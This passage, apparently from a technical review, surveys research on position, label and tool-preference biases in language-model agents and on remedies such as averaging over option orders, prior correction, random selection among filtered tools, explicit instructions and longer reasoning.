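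The measured gains from averaging over orders are well short of the ideal 30 points in the example. Zheng and colleagues averaged the answer probabilities of 20 models over all rotations, which raised accuracy on MMLU by 4.9 points but took four times the computation. In Khan and colleagues' tests, using four orders added 5.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, with most of the gain coming from the second order. Answering exam questions is a different task from choosing tools, and many exam errors are unrelated to order, so combining answers across orders can't correct them.

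Averaging made the answers much more stable. Khan and colleagues compared the answer averaged over the four rotations of the option list with the answer averaged over the four rotations of the reversed list. The two differed for 19% of questions in the smaller model, compared with 42% for single orders. Rotating a list keeps most neighbouring options next to each other, which may explain why some disagreement remained.

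The method of combining the answers hardly affects accuracy. Khan and colleagues compared a majority vote with averages of the probabilities and of their logarithms, and the differences in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. This is useful for agents because many commercial models return only text, and a majority vote doesn't require probabilities.

Unlike shuffling, voting strengthens any preference for a particular tool. Suppose five services are equally good, but one receives 46% of single calls because of its name and the others share the rest equally. If the calls vary independently, that service wins about 65% of five-call votes. Voting suits a task with a best option, but is a poor choice for an owner who wants to divide calls evenly between interchangeable providers.

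### More orders or more precise weights

A developer who runs a model on local hardware can use the same computing resources to run extra option orders or to keep the model's weights more precise. *Bits or permutations?*, published by Khan and colleagues in November 2026, compared these two uses on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. Models normally store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the amount of data the machine has to read on each pass through the model, but it can make the answers worse. The study used this amount to measure computing use. A pass with 6-bit weights reads 0.39 times as much weight data as a 16-bit pass.

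| Several orders | One order | Cost (16-bit passes) | Accuracy difference, 0.6B | Accuracy difference, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, two orders | 16 bits | 0.78 against 1.00 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| 4 bits, two orders | 8 bits | 0.53 against 0.52 | −8.3 | −2.1 |
| 4 bits, four orders | 16 bits | 1.06 against 1.00 | −1.7 (uncertain) | −0.7 (uncertain) |
| 3 bits, two orders | 6 bits | 0.41 against 0.39 | −25.5 | −41.3 |

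The differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means the extra orders did better. Rounding to 6 bits lost no accuracy, so the savings could be used to run a second order. Below 6 bits, rounding reduced accuracy more than averaging raised it. At 3 bits both models were close to guessing, and extra orders barely helped because little knowledge was left to recover.

Averaging helped most where rounding had made the position bias worse. At 4 bits, the smaller model put 78% of its answers in slot A, and averaging over four option orders raised its accuracy by 12.6 points, from 35.1% to 47.8%. That was still below the 49.4% from a single 16-bit pass.

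The resulting rule is to use 6-bit weights and put the remaining budget toward running up to four orders. If the budget is too small for one 6-bit pass, 4 bits and a single order do best. If the machine processes all the orders together, it reads the weights only once, so extra orders add almost nothing by this measure. The rule comes from two very small models that answered without reasoning, and from the simplest rounding method. Better methods lose less at 3 and 4 bits, so the point at which extra orders stop being worthwhile would probably move.

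### Subtracting an estimated label preference

Voting requires running the rotations on every request. PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), a method by Zheng and colleagues, runs them only on a small sample of requests and corrects each remaining request with a single call. It works on models that answer with a label such as "A", and it needs the probability that the model gives to each label.

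The method treats each of these probabilities as a product of two factors. One is the model's general preference for the label, called the prior, and the other is its belief in the option that carries the label:

P_observed(label) ∝ P_prior(label) × P_belief(option under that label)

Since A always comes first, the prior includes position bias as well as label bias, and there is no need to separate them. The developer then proceeds as follows:

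1. Show the model a sample of requests, perhaps 5% of the total, in every rotation, and record the probability of each label.
2. For each request, average the logarithm of each label's probability over the rotations. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Every option appears once under every label, so the belief terms add the same amount to each label's average, and any remaining difference between labels comes from the prior.
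3. Convert these averages back into probabilities that sum to one, which gives the prior for that request. Average the priors over the sample.
4. For every other request, call the model once, divide each label's probability by its prior, and pick the label with the highest result.

Suppose that, without label bias, a model would choose service X with probability 0.6 and service Y with probability 0.4, and that its prior is 0.7 for label A and 0.3 for label B. When X is labeled A, the model gives A a probability of 0.78 and B 0.22. When Y is labeled A, it gives A 0.61 and B 0.39. Averaging the log probabilities for each label across the two orders, then exponentiating and normalizing, recovers the prior of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 on a later request, dividing by the prior yields scores of 0.86 and 1.33, so the corrected choice is B instead of A.

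To measure the remaining bias, Zheng and colleagues grouped the questions by the label of the right answer, computed the model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. A smaller standard deviation means less bias. The table gives the average change over 20 models, in percentage points, on science questions with four options and common-sense questions with five.

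| Method | Cost | Bias, science | Accuracy, science | Bias, common sense | Accuracy, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over all rotations | 4 or 5 times | −8.6 | +5.7 | −11.2 | +7.9 |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 or 1.2 times | −5.6 | +1.3 | −6.9 | +1.7 |

PriDe achieved more than 60% of the reduction in bias with a small fraction of the extra computation, but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. The smaller accuracy gain makes sense because a single prior can correct only the model's average bias, not biases that vary between requests, such as towards A on one and D on another. Ok and colleagues likewise found that such a correction barely changes the flip rate.

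PriDe can also increase bias in a model that has little to begin with. On the science questions, it raised Llama-2-70B's spread from 2.3 points to 5.2. The estimated prior did not always match the size of the bias in the model's choices, and Zheng and colleagues suspect this is due to poorly calibrated probabilities. Developers should therefore test PriDe on held-out requests before using it on a model that already shows little bias.

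Dividing by the prior is also hard to apply to agents because commercial services rarely return the probabilities. Didenko and colleagues point out that this leaves reordering as the only workable remedy through a text-only interface. Zheng and colleagues approximated the probabilities for GPT-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers per prompt, but this removes the method's advantage of needing little computation. An agent that reasons before it answers has also usually settled on an option by the time it writes the label. The label's probability is then probably close to one, so dividing by the prior would not change the answer.

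### Preferences that survive reordering

None of these methods targets a preference for the tool itself. *BiasBusters* measures this preference in the most detail. Blankenstein and colleagues took tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace of outside services that programs can call, and formed ten groups of five tools, with the tools in each group doing the same job. They found candidates by comparing tool descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any tool that did not belong, and checked the groups by hand. For each group they prepared 100 requests that all five tools could answer, and ran each request with all five rotations of the tool list. Each model wrote brief reasoning and then made at most one call.

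The table gives two distances from an even split, one over tools and one over positions, each averaged over the ten groups. The combined score is the mean of the two.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
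| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

An agent that always called the same tool, or always called the first tool listed, would have a combined score of 0.4, so scores of 0.25 to 0.38 are high. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger Qwen3 models were less biased than smaller ones, so current frontier agents may be less biased too.

Position tended to influence a model's choice mainly when the model had no strong preference for one tool in the group. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 favoured the same tools, so a developer could not expect to cancel the preference by switching between them. GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA behaved differently.

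Blankenstein and colleagues altered the tools' names, descriptions and parameters to see how each affected the models' choices. Descriptions mattered most. For Gemini, replacing the descriptions and parameter notes with random text shifted 45% of the calls. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted 42%, and swapping it with the least popular tool's description shifted 34%. Changing the names had a smaller and less predictable effect.

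Scrambling the tools' descriptions and parameters made Gemini's choices less even, raising their distance from an even split from the normal 0.365 to about 0.42 to 0.43. With no meaningful text to compare, the model apparently relied on other cues. But swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reduced the bias, probably because the descriptions then worked against whatever else made the popular tool attractive.

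The researchers also tried to predict each tool's popularity from seven features. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description resembled the users' requests, but the correlation reached only 0.41 for Qwen3 and was not statistically significant for GPT-4.1 mini. A linear model using all seven features explained between 14% and 39% of the variation. Promotional words had no clear effect, although praise had a 43-point effect in Wang's experiment. This analysis could easily have missed such an effect because it compared 50 real tools that differed in many ways, whereas Wang added strong praise to otherwise identical tools.

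Exposure during training also explains part of the preference. When Blankenstein and colleagues exposed Qwen3-8B to a rarely chosen tool during training, the model chose it more often, but still less than the 20% of the time an even split would give.

### Filtering and drawing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues argue that randomising the order of the tools can deal with position bias, but that a preference for particular tools "requires deeper intervention". The first claim follows from their method, which places each tool once in every position, so the tool bias in the table is what remains after reordering. Shuffling would not change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tool bias of 0.370. DeepSeek would benefit more, because most of its bias was positional.

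The proposed remedy doesn't change any weights. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools, and returns every tool that can do the job. The program then picks one of these at random and gives the main model only that tool to call. The main model is still biased, but its bias can no longer affect which tool is chosen.

Reordering was not enough to correct the bias, but this remedy reduced it without changing the model's weights. GPT-4.1 mini's tool bias fell from 0.338 to 0.108, its position bias from 0.422 to 0.079, and the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. Some bias remained, since with 500 calls per group, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.04. In the weather group, one service still received too few calls, possibly because the main model had trouble using it even when it was the only one available.

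The random draw is essential, because shortening the list does not reliably reduce the bias on its own. In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3 235B only two, three or four of the five sentiment-analysis tools, and the bias rose or fell depending on which tools remained.

The remedy also depends on how well the filter works. Blankenstein and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B as a filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of which were suitable. Of the tools it returned, 99.6% were suitable, but it found 88.6% of the suitable tools and returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. When only two tools were suitable, it found 77% of them.

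Missed tools matter more than the average suggests if the filter keeps overlooking the same one. That tool's provider then receives almost no calls, and the bias has moved from the main model to the filter. If the misses are spread across tools, each provider loses only a little. Developers should therefore measure how often the filter finds each tool. The near-perfect precision may also not carry over to harder cases, such as Wang's file tool with its 5 MB limit, where the right choice depends on a detail in the description.

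Drawing at random is right only when the remaining tools are equally good. Suppose two weather services pass the filter, and one succeeds on 95% of requests and the other on 70%. A random draw succeeds 82.5% of the time, while a biased agent that picks the better service in 80% of cases succeeds 90% of the time. Switching to the random draw would split the calls evenly but cause 75 more failures per 1,000 requests. A developer who has measured the success rates can keep the filter and replace the draw with a rule that picks the most reliable suitable tool. If the best choice depends on details of each request that no such rule captures, the agent has to make the choice.

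## Changing the instructions, labels and task description

When the agent has to make the choice itself, a developer can still change the text it works from. For the weather agent, the developer could warn it that service names may be misleading, tell it to try every service once, or replace the names with neutral codes. The developer could also give it better information for choosing, such as the user's priorities and each service's past success rate. All of these changes are easy to make, but some work much better than others, and some lead an agent to choose worse when its first guess was right.

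### Warnings and instructions to explore

Austin and colleagues compared several of these changes on a small task in which an agent chose ten times among three options that gave 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main results, each option's reward was fixed, so a single try revealed it. They presented the task as an abstract bandit, as a choice of fields to farm and as clothing recommendations. They ran every condition ten times on each of three models, Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and shuffled the options before each run.

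Regret in this study ranges from 0, for an agent that always chooses the best option, to 1, for one that always chooses the worst. An agent that tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 25 points on one step and 50 on another, out of a possible 500, which gives a regret of 0.15. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that never receives the labels, also scores 0.15. An agent that reliably scores well below 0.15 must therefore be getting useful information from the labels.

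The labels were ranks such as "Highest Reward", adjectives such as "excellent" and "awful", names with real-world meaning such as "Arid Desert", or random strings such as "f4tjo5". In the misleading version, the researchers swapped the labels of the best and worst options.

In the bandit version, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00 with helpful ranks, 0.79 with misleading ranks and 0.16 with random strings. With misleading ranks, it tried an average of only 1.7 of the three options per run, so it often stayed with the option called "Highest Reward" even though each visit earned just 25 points. In the clothing version, OLMo chose the "Highest Reward" option on every step of every run, for a regret of 1.00.

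The researchers then added a warning to the prompt: "Action names may be misleading and are not guaranteed to correlate with reward." In another version, they kept the warning and added "Make sure to explore". The table gives each model's regret, averaged over the eight combinations of scenario and meaningful label.

| Model | Labels | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and "explore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
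| Qwen3-32B | Helpful | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | Misleading | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Helpful | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Misleading | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Helpful | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Misleading | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Both additions usually lower regret when the labels mislead and raise it when they help. An agent that follows the labels loses nothing if they are right and up to 50 points per step if they are wrong. An agent that tries every option once loses 75 points either way. Any instruction that makes the agent rely less on labels and more on trying the options therefore moves its regret towards 0.15 in both cases.

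For Qwen and OLMo, the warning alone recovered only a small part of the loss from misleading labels, but adding the instruction to explore recovered most of it. Austin and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an agent told directly to explore no longer has to work out how much to explore. They did not test the instruction without the warning, so its separate effect is unknown.

The combined instruction lowers average regret only if labels mislead often enough. For Qwen, it added 0.12 to the regret when labels were helpful and removed 0.29 when they were misleading, so labels would have to mislead in more than about 29% of tasks. For OLMo the threshold is under 10%. Both thresholds would fall in longer runs, because the agent explores only once, while a bad label adds regret at every step. Trying each option once would add 1.5% of the maximum regret over 100 steps, compared with 15% over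 ten.

The warning's effect varied widely. In the farming version with misleading ranks, it cut OLMo's regret from 0.91 to 0.43. In the clothing version with misleading item names, OLMo's regret barely changed from 0.91. Qwen's regret with misleading field names rose from 0.28 to 0.45. With ten runs per condition, chance could account for some of these differences, but a warning that worked on one task may still not work on the next.

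Gemini was the exception. It had no limit on its reasoning, while the other two models were limited to 150 tokens, and it already tried every option in most conditions. The warning removed nearly all of its excess regret. The instruction to explore then raised its regret again in every condition, including those with random strings, because it kept returning to options it had already found to be worse. "Make sure to explore" has no stopping point. An instruction to try each option once and then keep choosing the best would probably have avoided this when payments are constant, but Austin and colleagues did not test one.

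### Neutral labels

Replacing the labels with random strings removes the misleading hint, so the agent does not have to ignore it. Qwen's regret was then 0.15 or 0.16 in all three scenarios, and Gemini's was 0.15. Qwen did worse with misleading labels and both instructions, averaging 0.26. But random strings also remove any useful hint, and Qwen's average regret with helpful labels was only 0.06.

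Neutral labels did not help OLMo nearly as much. With random strings, its regret was 0.29 in the bandit version and 0.47 in the other two, which is little better than the 0.50 an agent would average by picking an option at random and never leaving it. In the farming version, it tried an average of 1.4 of the three fields per run, so it remained greedy even when the labels had no meaning. When the warning and the order to explore were added to the random strings, OLMo tried every option in every run and its regret fell to between 0.16 and 0.22.

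A developer who replaces real tool names with codes has to keep a table that maps each code to its tool and keep the codes fixed during a run. Random strings are safer than "A" to "E", which can introduce label bias. Editing descriptions takes more care than replacing names, because descriptions contain the facts that determine whether a tool can do the job. For example, a developer can delete promotional words such as "world-class" while keeping limits such as "accepts files up to 5 MB".

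Neutral labels also help in testing. An agent that performs well with natural names may be learning from results, or the names may have suggested the right actions. If its performance collapses when the developer replaces the names with codes, it was relying on the names and could fail where they are misleading.

### A summary of past results

An agent that chooses repeatedly also needs a record of what happened before, and the form of that record affects how well it explores. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems with many different prompts. The only combination that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a history summarised by an outside program.

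Austin and colleagues based their prompt on the best one from that study. It lists each option with the number of times the agent has chosen it and its average reward so far. They also ran Qwen3-32B with the raw log of actions and rewards. The table compares the two.

| Labels and scenario | Regret, raw log | Regret, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, bandit | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random strings, farming | 0.38 | 0.15 |
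| Misleading field names, farming | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Misleading ranks, bandit | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Misleading ranks, farming | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The summary improved results in all of these conditions, so the 2024 finding still partly holds for a newer model. But exploration no longer requires a summary. When the labels were random strings, Qwen tried at least two of the three options per run from the raw log. A summary also wasn't enough to overcome a label as strong as "Highest Reward".

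A summary probably helps because it lists untried options with a count of zero, whereas in a raw log the agent has to notice that they are missing. It also replaces forty lines recording the same call with one line and a number, which may reduce frequency bias by giving the agent less repetition to copy. For a bandit with stable rewards, counts and averages are all the agent needs, but for a weather agent, a single average would hide differences between locations, so the developer could keep separate totals for each region.

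The reward scale also affects how much the agent explores. Austin and colleagues lowered all rewards by 100 points, so the options gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. This changed neither the gaps between the options nor the best strategy, but OLMo explored much more. Its average regret fell from 0.82 to about 0.32 with misleading labels and stayed at 0.12 with helpful ones. With random strings as labels, its regret in the farming version fell from 0.47 to 0.14.

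To test whether the reward's sign or size was responsible, Austin and colleagues forced the agent to start with the option with the most attractive label, gave it a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it switched on the next step. OLMo and Qwen switched far more often when the reward was negative. In Gemini, the effect appeared only with item names in the clothing version. The size of the reward had no consistent effect. The researchers attribute the pattern to reward conventions in the pretraining data, which they say lead a model to treat any positive number as a good result.

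They present this as a further bias, but developers might be able to use it as a correction. Reporting a service's result as 12 points below target, instead of as a 78% success rate, gives the agent a reason to try another service. This needs testing on longer runs before anyone adopts it, since an agent that receives only negative numbers might keep abandoning the best available option.

### Telling a shopping agent to ignore position

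The bandit experiments concern misleading labels. For position bias, the most detailed test of instructions comes from online shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built ACES, a mock online shop where an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. Before each trial, the program shuffles the products, randomly changes their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigns badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because none of these features depends on the product's real quality, differences in the agent's choices show each feature's effect.

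The researchers fitted a model in which each product has a score U, made up of contributions from its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent buys product i is

Pᵢ = exp(Uᵢ) / Σ exp(Uⱼ)

If the top row adds β_top to a product's score and price contributes β_price × ln(price), a seller who moves up from the bottom row can multiply the price by

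λ = exp(−β_top / β_price)

and keep the same chance of a sale. For Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025, β_top was 1.250 and β_price was −1.740, so λ was 2.05. The top row was worth a price increase of 105%.

The researchers then changed the prompt. One version included the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and an instruction to judge only by the listed attributes. Another kept this text and added that the user was price sensitive. For each prompt, the table gives the price increase that offsets the effect of moving a product to the top row, calculated from the September 2025 estimates.

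| Model | Original prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

After the models were explicitly told to ignore position, placement in the top row still offset a price increase of 75% or more for two of the three. Besbes and colleagues report no significant change in the position effects for Claude and GPT-4.1. Their standard errors suggest a small real reduction in Claude's top-row effect, but not nearly enough to correct the bias.

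Telling the agents to ignore position also failed to remove the bias when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. For Claude, the odds of choosing the first product were 7.5 times those of choosing the last with the original prompt, and 7.0 times with the instruction. For GPT-4.1, the ratio fell from 2.9 to 2.1. Position bias in these agents is therefore not a side effect of reading a web page as an image.

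The models also favoured different positions. On the web page, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row and GPT-4.1 the top left corner. In the text list, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third product. These preferences can change without any action by the developer. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The preview had slightly disfavoured the top row, but with the final version, products there had 1.8 times the odds of being chosen as those below. The bestselling office lamp and toilet paper also changed. Between August and September 2025, the final version's top-row advantage grew from 1.4 to 1.9 times the odds, although the model name stayed the same. Claude and GPT-4.1 were stable over the same weeks.

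A developer who has tuned a prompt or option order to one model's position bias should measure that bias again after every model update, and occasionally between updates.

Work on newer models suggests that position still matters, though less uniformly. A later presentation of the ACES results, which includes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, again reports position effects that differ between models. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents inspected lower-ranked listings less often, as people do, but the drop was smaller. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choice mainly when they ran at low reasoning effort. The figures on the instruction to ignore position come from 2025 models, so a developer would have to repeat that test on a current agent.

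### Stating what the user wants

In the ACES table, the largest change came from adding to the prompt that price matters to the user. The standard prompt says that the user has given no particular requirements, so the agent has to decide what a typical person would want. Including the user's concern about price gives the agent a reason to prefer one product over another, and position has less influence on its choice.

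*A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 audit of AI shoppers, found a related pattern across models. Agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other cues had little influence. The first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price in models that were sensitive to price, but more than 80% in Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which barely responded to price. This compares models rather than prompts, so it cannot prove that a clear criterion weakens position bias, although it suggests this.

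A stated criterion can dominate the decision at the expense of other factors. When GPT-4.1 was told that the user was price sensitive, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by 165%, compared with 18% under the original prompt. The weight it gave to ratings fell by almost half, and the "Overall Pick" badge lost nearly all of its influence. This is an improvement for a user who wants the cheapest acceptable product, but a user who mentioned the budget only in passing may end up with a worse purchase than under the original position bias.

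In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with a wider range of preferences. They built ABxLab, a program that alters each web page before the agent receives it. According to the MIT Media Lab, because ABxLab edits the page's code, researchers can run experiments on existing websites instead of building new ones. The agents opened two similar products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. The study used 50 pairs of products, 17 models and more than 80,000 trials.

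In the main experiment, the program added a persuasive sentence to one of the products or to neither. The sentence could be a claim that experts recommended the product or that it was a best seller, a discount offer, or an announcement that a newer version was available. It made a product more likely to be chosen by an average of 37 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for GPT-5, compared with 10 among 30 people who chose between the same products. When the two products had identical ratings and prices, the effect grew to 56 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 for GPT-5. Position also had the most influence when the options differed little in other ways.

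Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a sentence about the user. When it read "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the persuasive text lost almost all its effect and occasionally had the opposite one, while price and ratings kept their influence. When the sentence described a user who highly values expert recommendations, the agents followed the recommendation almost every time and largely disregarded price and ratings. Statements about price and ratings worked the same way. Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches, because each one reorganised the whole decision instead of slightly adjusting one attribute's weight.

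Another of their tests, which varied how far apart the two products were in price and rating, suggests why. Even doubling the price had only a modest effect on the choice. The agents seemed to respond more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. A user who says "I'm on a tight budget" might then get a poorly rated product that costs a few cents less. The developer can reduce this risk by writing the preference as a limit, such as the cheapest product with a rating of at least 4.5, so that a small saving can't outweigh a large loss of quality. This follows from the agents' behavior, but the study did not test it.

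A more detailed task description can reduce some biases and increase others. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models multiple-choice scenarios based on human cognitive biases and varied the amount of detail in the prompts. More detail reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but it increased overattribution, the tendency to explain what people do by their character instead of their circumstances, by up to 8.8%. The extra detail may have given the models more material for the wrong explanation. The study used single questions about judgement, not repeated choices among tools, so the figures are weak evidence of how much an agent would gain.

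### When an instruction to ignore something works

Agents can sometimes ignore information when told to. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, agents almost completely disregarded expert recommendations when told that the user distrusts experts, which is in effect an order to disregard those recommendations.

The ACES prompt that forbade any influence from position also told the agent to judge products by their title, price, ratings and reviews "and perhaps tags", a tentative reference to badges. In the text list, the weight of the "Overall Pick" badge fell by 42 to 51% under this prompt. Despite the explicit ban, the weight of each model's favourite position fell less, by 3% for Claude, 24% for Gemini and 31% for GPT-4.1.

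The likely reason is that a badge or an expert's recommendation is part of the text the agent reasons about. The agent can weigh it as an argument for a product, so it can also ignore it. Position is rarely a reason to choose a product and, as in Wang's trials, works mainly as a tie-breaker. An agent told to ignore position still has to choose between two equally good products, and the instruction gives it no other way to do so. Adding a criterion such as price gives it one, if the products' prices differ.

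The same reasoning applies to the bandit task. The warning told the agent to distrust the labels but gave it no way to choose among three options it now knew nothing about. The order to explore gave it something to do next. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly. The researchers in both studies also kept the prohibition when they added the concrete instruction, so the experiments don't show whether the prohibition contributed anything.

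For the weather agent, a developer could write the whole procedure into the prompt. The agent first discards services that do not cover the location, then tries each remaining service until it has ten results for it, and from then on calls the one with the highest success rate for that region. If two services' success rates are within a percentage point of each other, it calls the cheaper one. Each step specifies a definite action and does not depend on the order of the list. If the services also tie on price, the program should choose between them at random, because asking the model to "pick one at random" would leave the choice subject to the model's bias.

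When a procedure is this complete, ordinary code can count calls and compare success rates without any position bias. A language model is needed only for the parts that depend on reading, such as deciding whether a service that covers "metropolitan France" can answer a question about Martinique.

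## Letting the model reason longer before it acts

When a developer cannot write out a decision as a procedure, they can let the model work through the options in text before it names an action. The oldest way is chain-of-thought prompting, which adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Many newer models have a built-in thinking mode that produces a long passage of reasoning before the reply, with a setting that controls how much effort or how many tokens the model uses for it.

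Position mainly affects the choice between options that the model scores almost equally, so reasoning should reduce position bias by separating the scores. For example, an agent that first works out which weather services cover Martinique may then score one service clearly above the others.

Longer reasoning can fail to correct a biased choice in two ways. The model may already favour a service and use the reasoning to justify choosing it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model has determined it before the reasoning begins. The model may also treat a misleading cue, such as the phrase "world-class" in a description, as evidence when it reasons.

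### Position bias

Li and colleagues ran their exam test both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions of the right answer. The prompts for the last two columns also contained five solved examples.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, with examples | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
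| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap in 13 of the 16 comparisons. GPT-5.2, whose gap was already small, did not improve. Some of the improvement in other models may reflect higher accuracy, since a model that makes few errors can have only a small gap.

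Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, and conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two models by one developer. Thinking mode did make V3.2's accuracy more even across positions, but V4's was already nearly even without it, and thinking mode lowered V4's overall accuracy.

The same two models became less sensitive to order when they had to find an answer in one of 20 documents. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking mode than without it. On about two thirds of them, the model without thinking mode failed to reconcile conflicting documents or overlooked the most relevant one. This fits the expected mechanism, but the researchers inferred the explanation from finished answers and did not test it.

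The closest evidence on agents comes from Wadi and Ma's 7,000 shopping sessions, in which a listing's position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. Some models also penalized listings in the middle of the page, and higher effort reduced this penalty in all of these models.

Buchanan and Foster instead found that reasoning first increased position bias in four small models that chose between two investment portfolios. They estimated the effect of position with and without an instruction to explain the reasoning before choosing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the estimated odds of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios from 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The bias also grew in Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Qwen3-8B went from slightly favoring the first portfolio to favoring the second by about 3 to 1. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly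 to the portfolios' returns and risks, but in all four the effect of position grew by a larger factor.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Reasoning slightly reduced its position bias on exam questions but increased it on portfolio choices, so the difference between the tasks probably matters more than the difference between the models. An exam question has a right answer that reasoning can find, but most of the portfolio choices required trading higher return against higher risk, and the prompt did not state how much risk the investor would accept.

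Another of Buchanan and Foster's tests supports this explanation. Seven open-weight models, answering without reasoning, were shown each pair of portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, position never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons. It determined 14% of choices that involved a trade-off and 42% of choices between portfolios of equal estimated value. Reasoning cannot identify a better option when both have the same value. But shopping also involves trade-offs, so this does not fully explain why higher effort helped in Wadi and Ma's sessions.

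### Finding when the choice settles

A developer can check whether a model reasons towards a choice or merely defends one by stopping the reasoning partway and asking for the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used this forced-action method on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent moved through a small grid of walls and open cells, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down. The method works as follows:

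1. Record the complete reasoning for one decision.
2. Cut the text at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart.
3. At each cut, append a fixed phrase that forces an immediate answer, and read the probability of each of the four moves.
4. Find the earliest cut after which the most probable move never changes again. This is the commitment point.

Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. So in this task, the agent usually had not chosen its move before it started to reason.

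The agent did favour moving right before it began reasoning. In decisions that ended in a move to the right, "right" started with a probability of 0.66. In decisions that ended in a move up or down, the chosen move started at only 0.14. The agent also settled on moves to the right earliest, 39% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 61% for moves down. This could be a bias towards the word "right", or the states that called for a move to the right may have been easier.

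Half of the reasoning came after the model had settled on its choice. Stopping at that point could save tokens, but a developer can identify it only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model's preference changed again later in 9% of cases.

More reasoning did not reliably lead to better moves either. In 46 decisions analysed more closely, the preferred move changed from a worse move to an optimal one 182 times and from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times. Three other decisions look like cases of the knowing–doing gap, because the agent tried to walk into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

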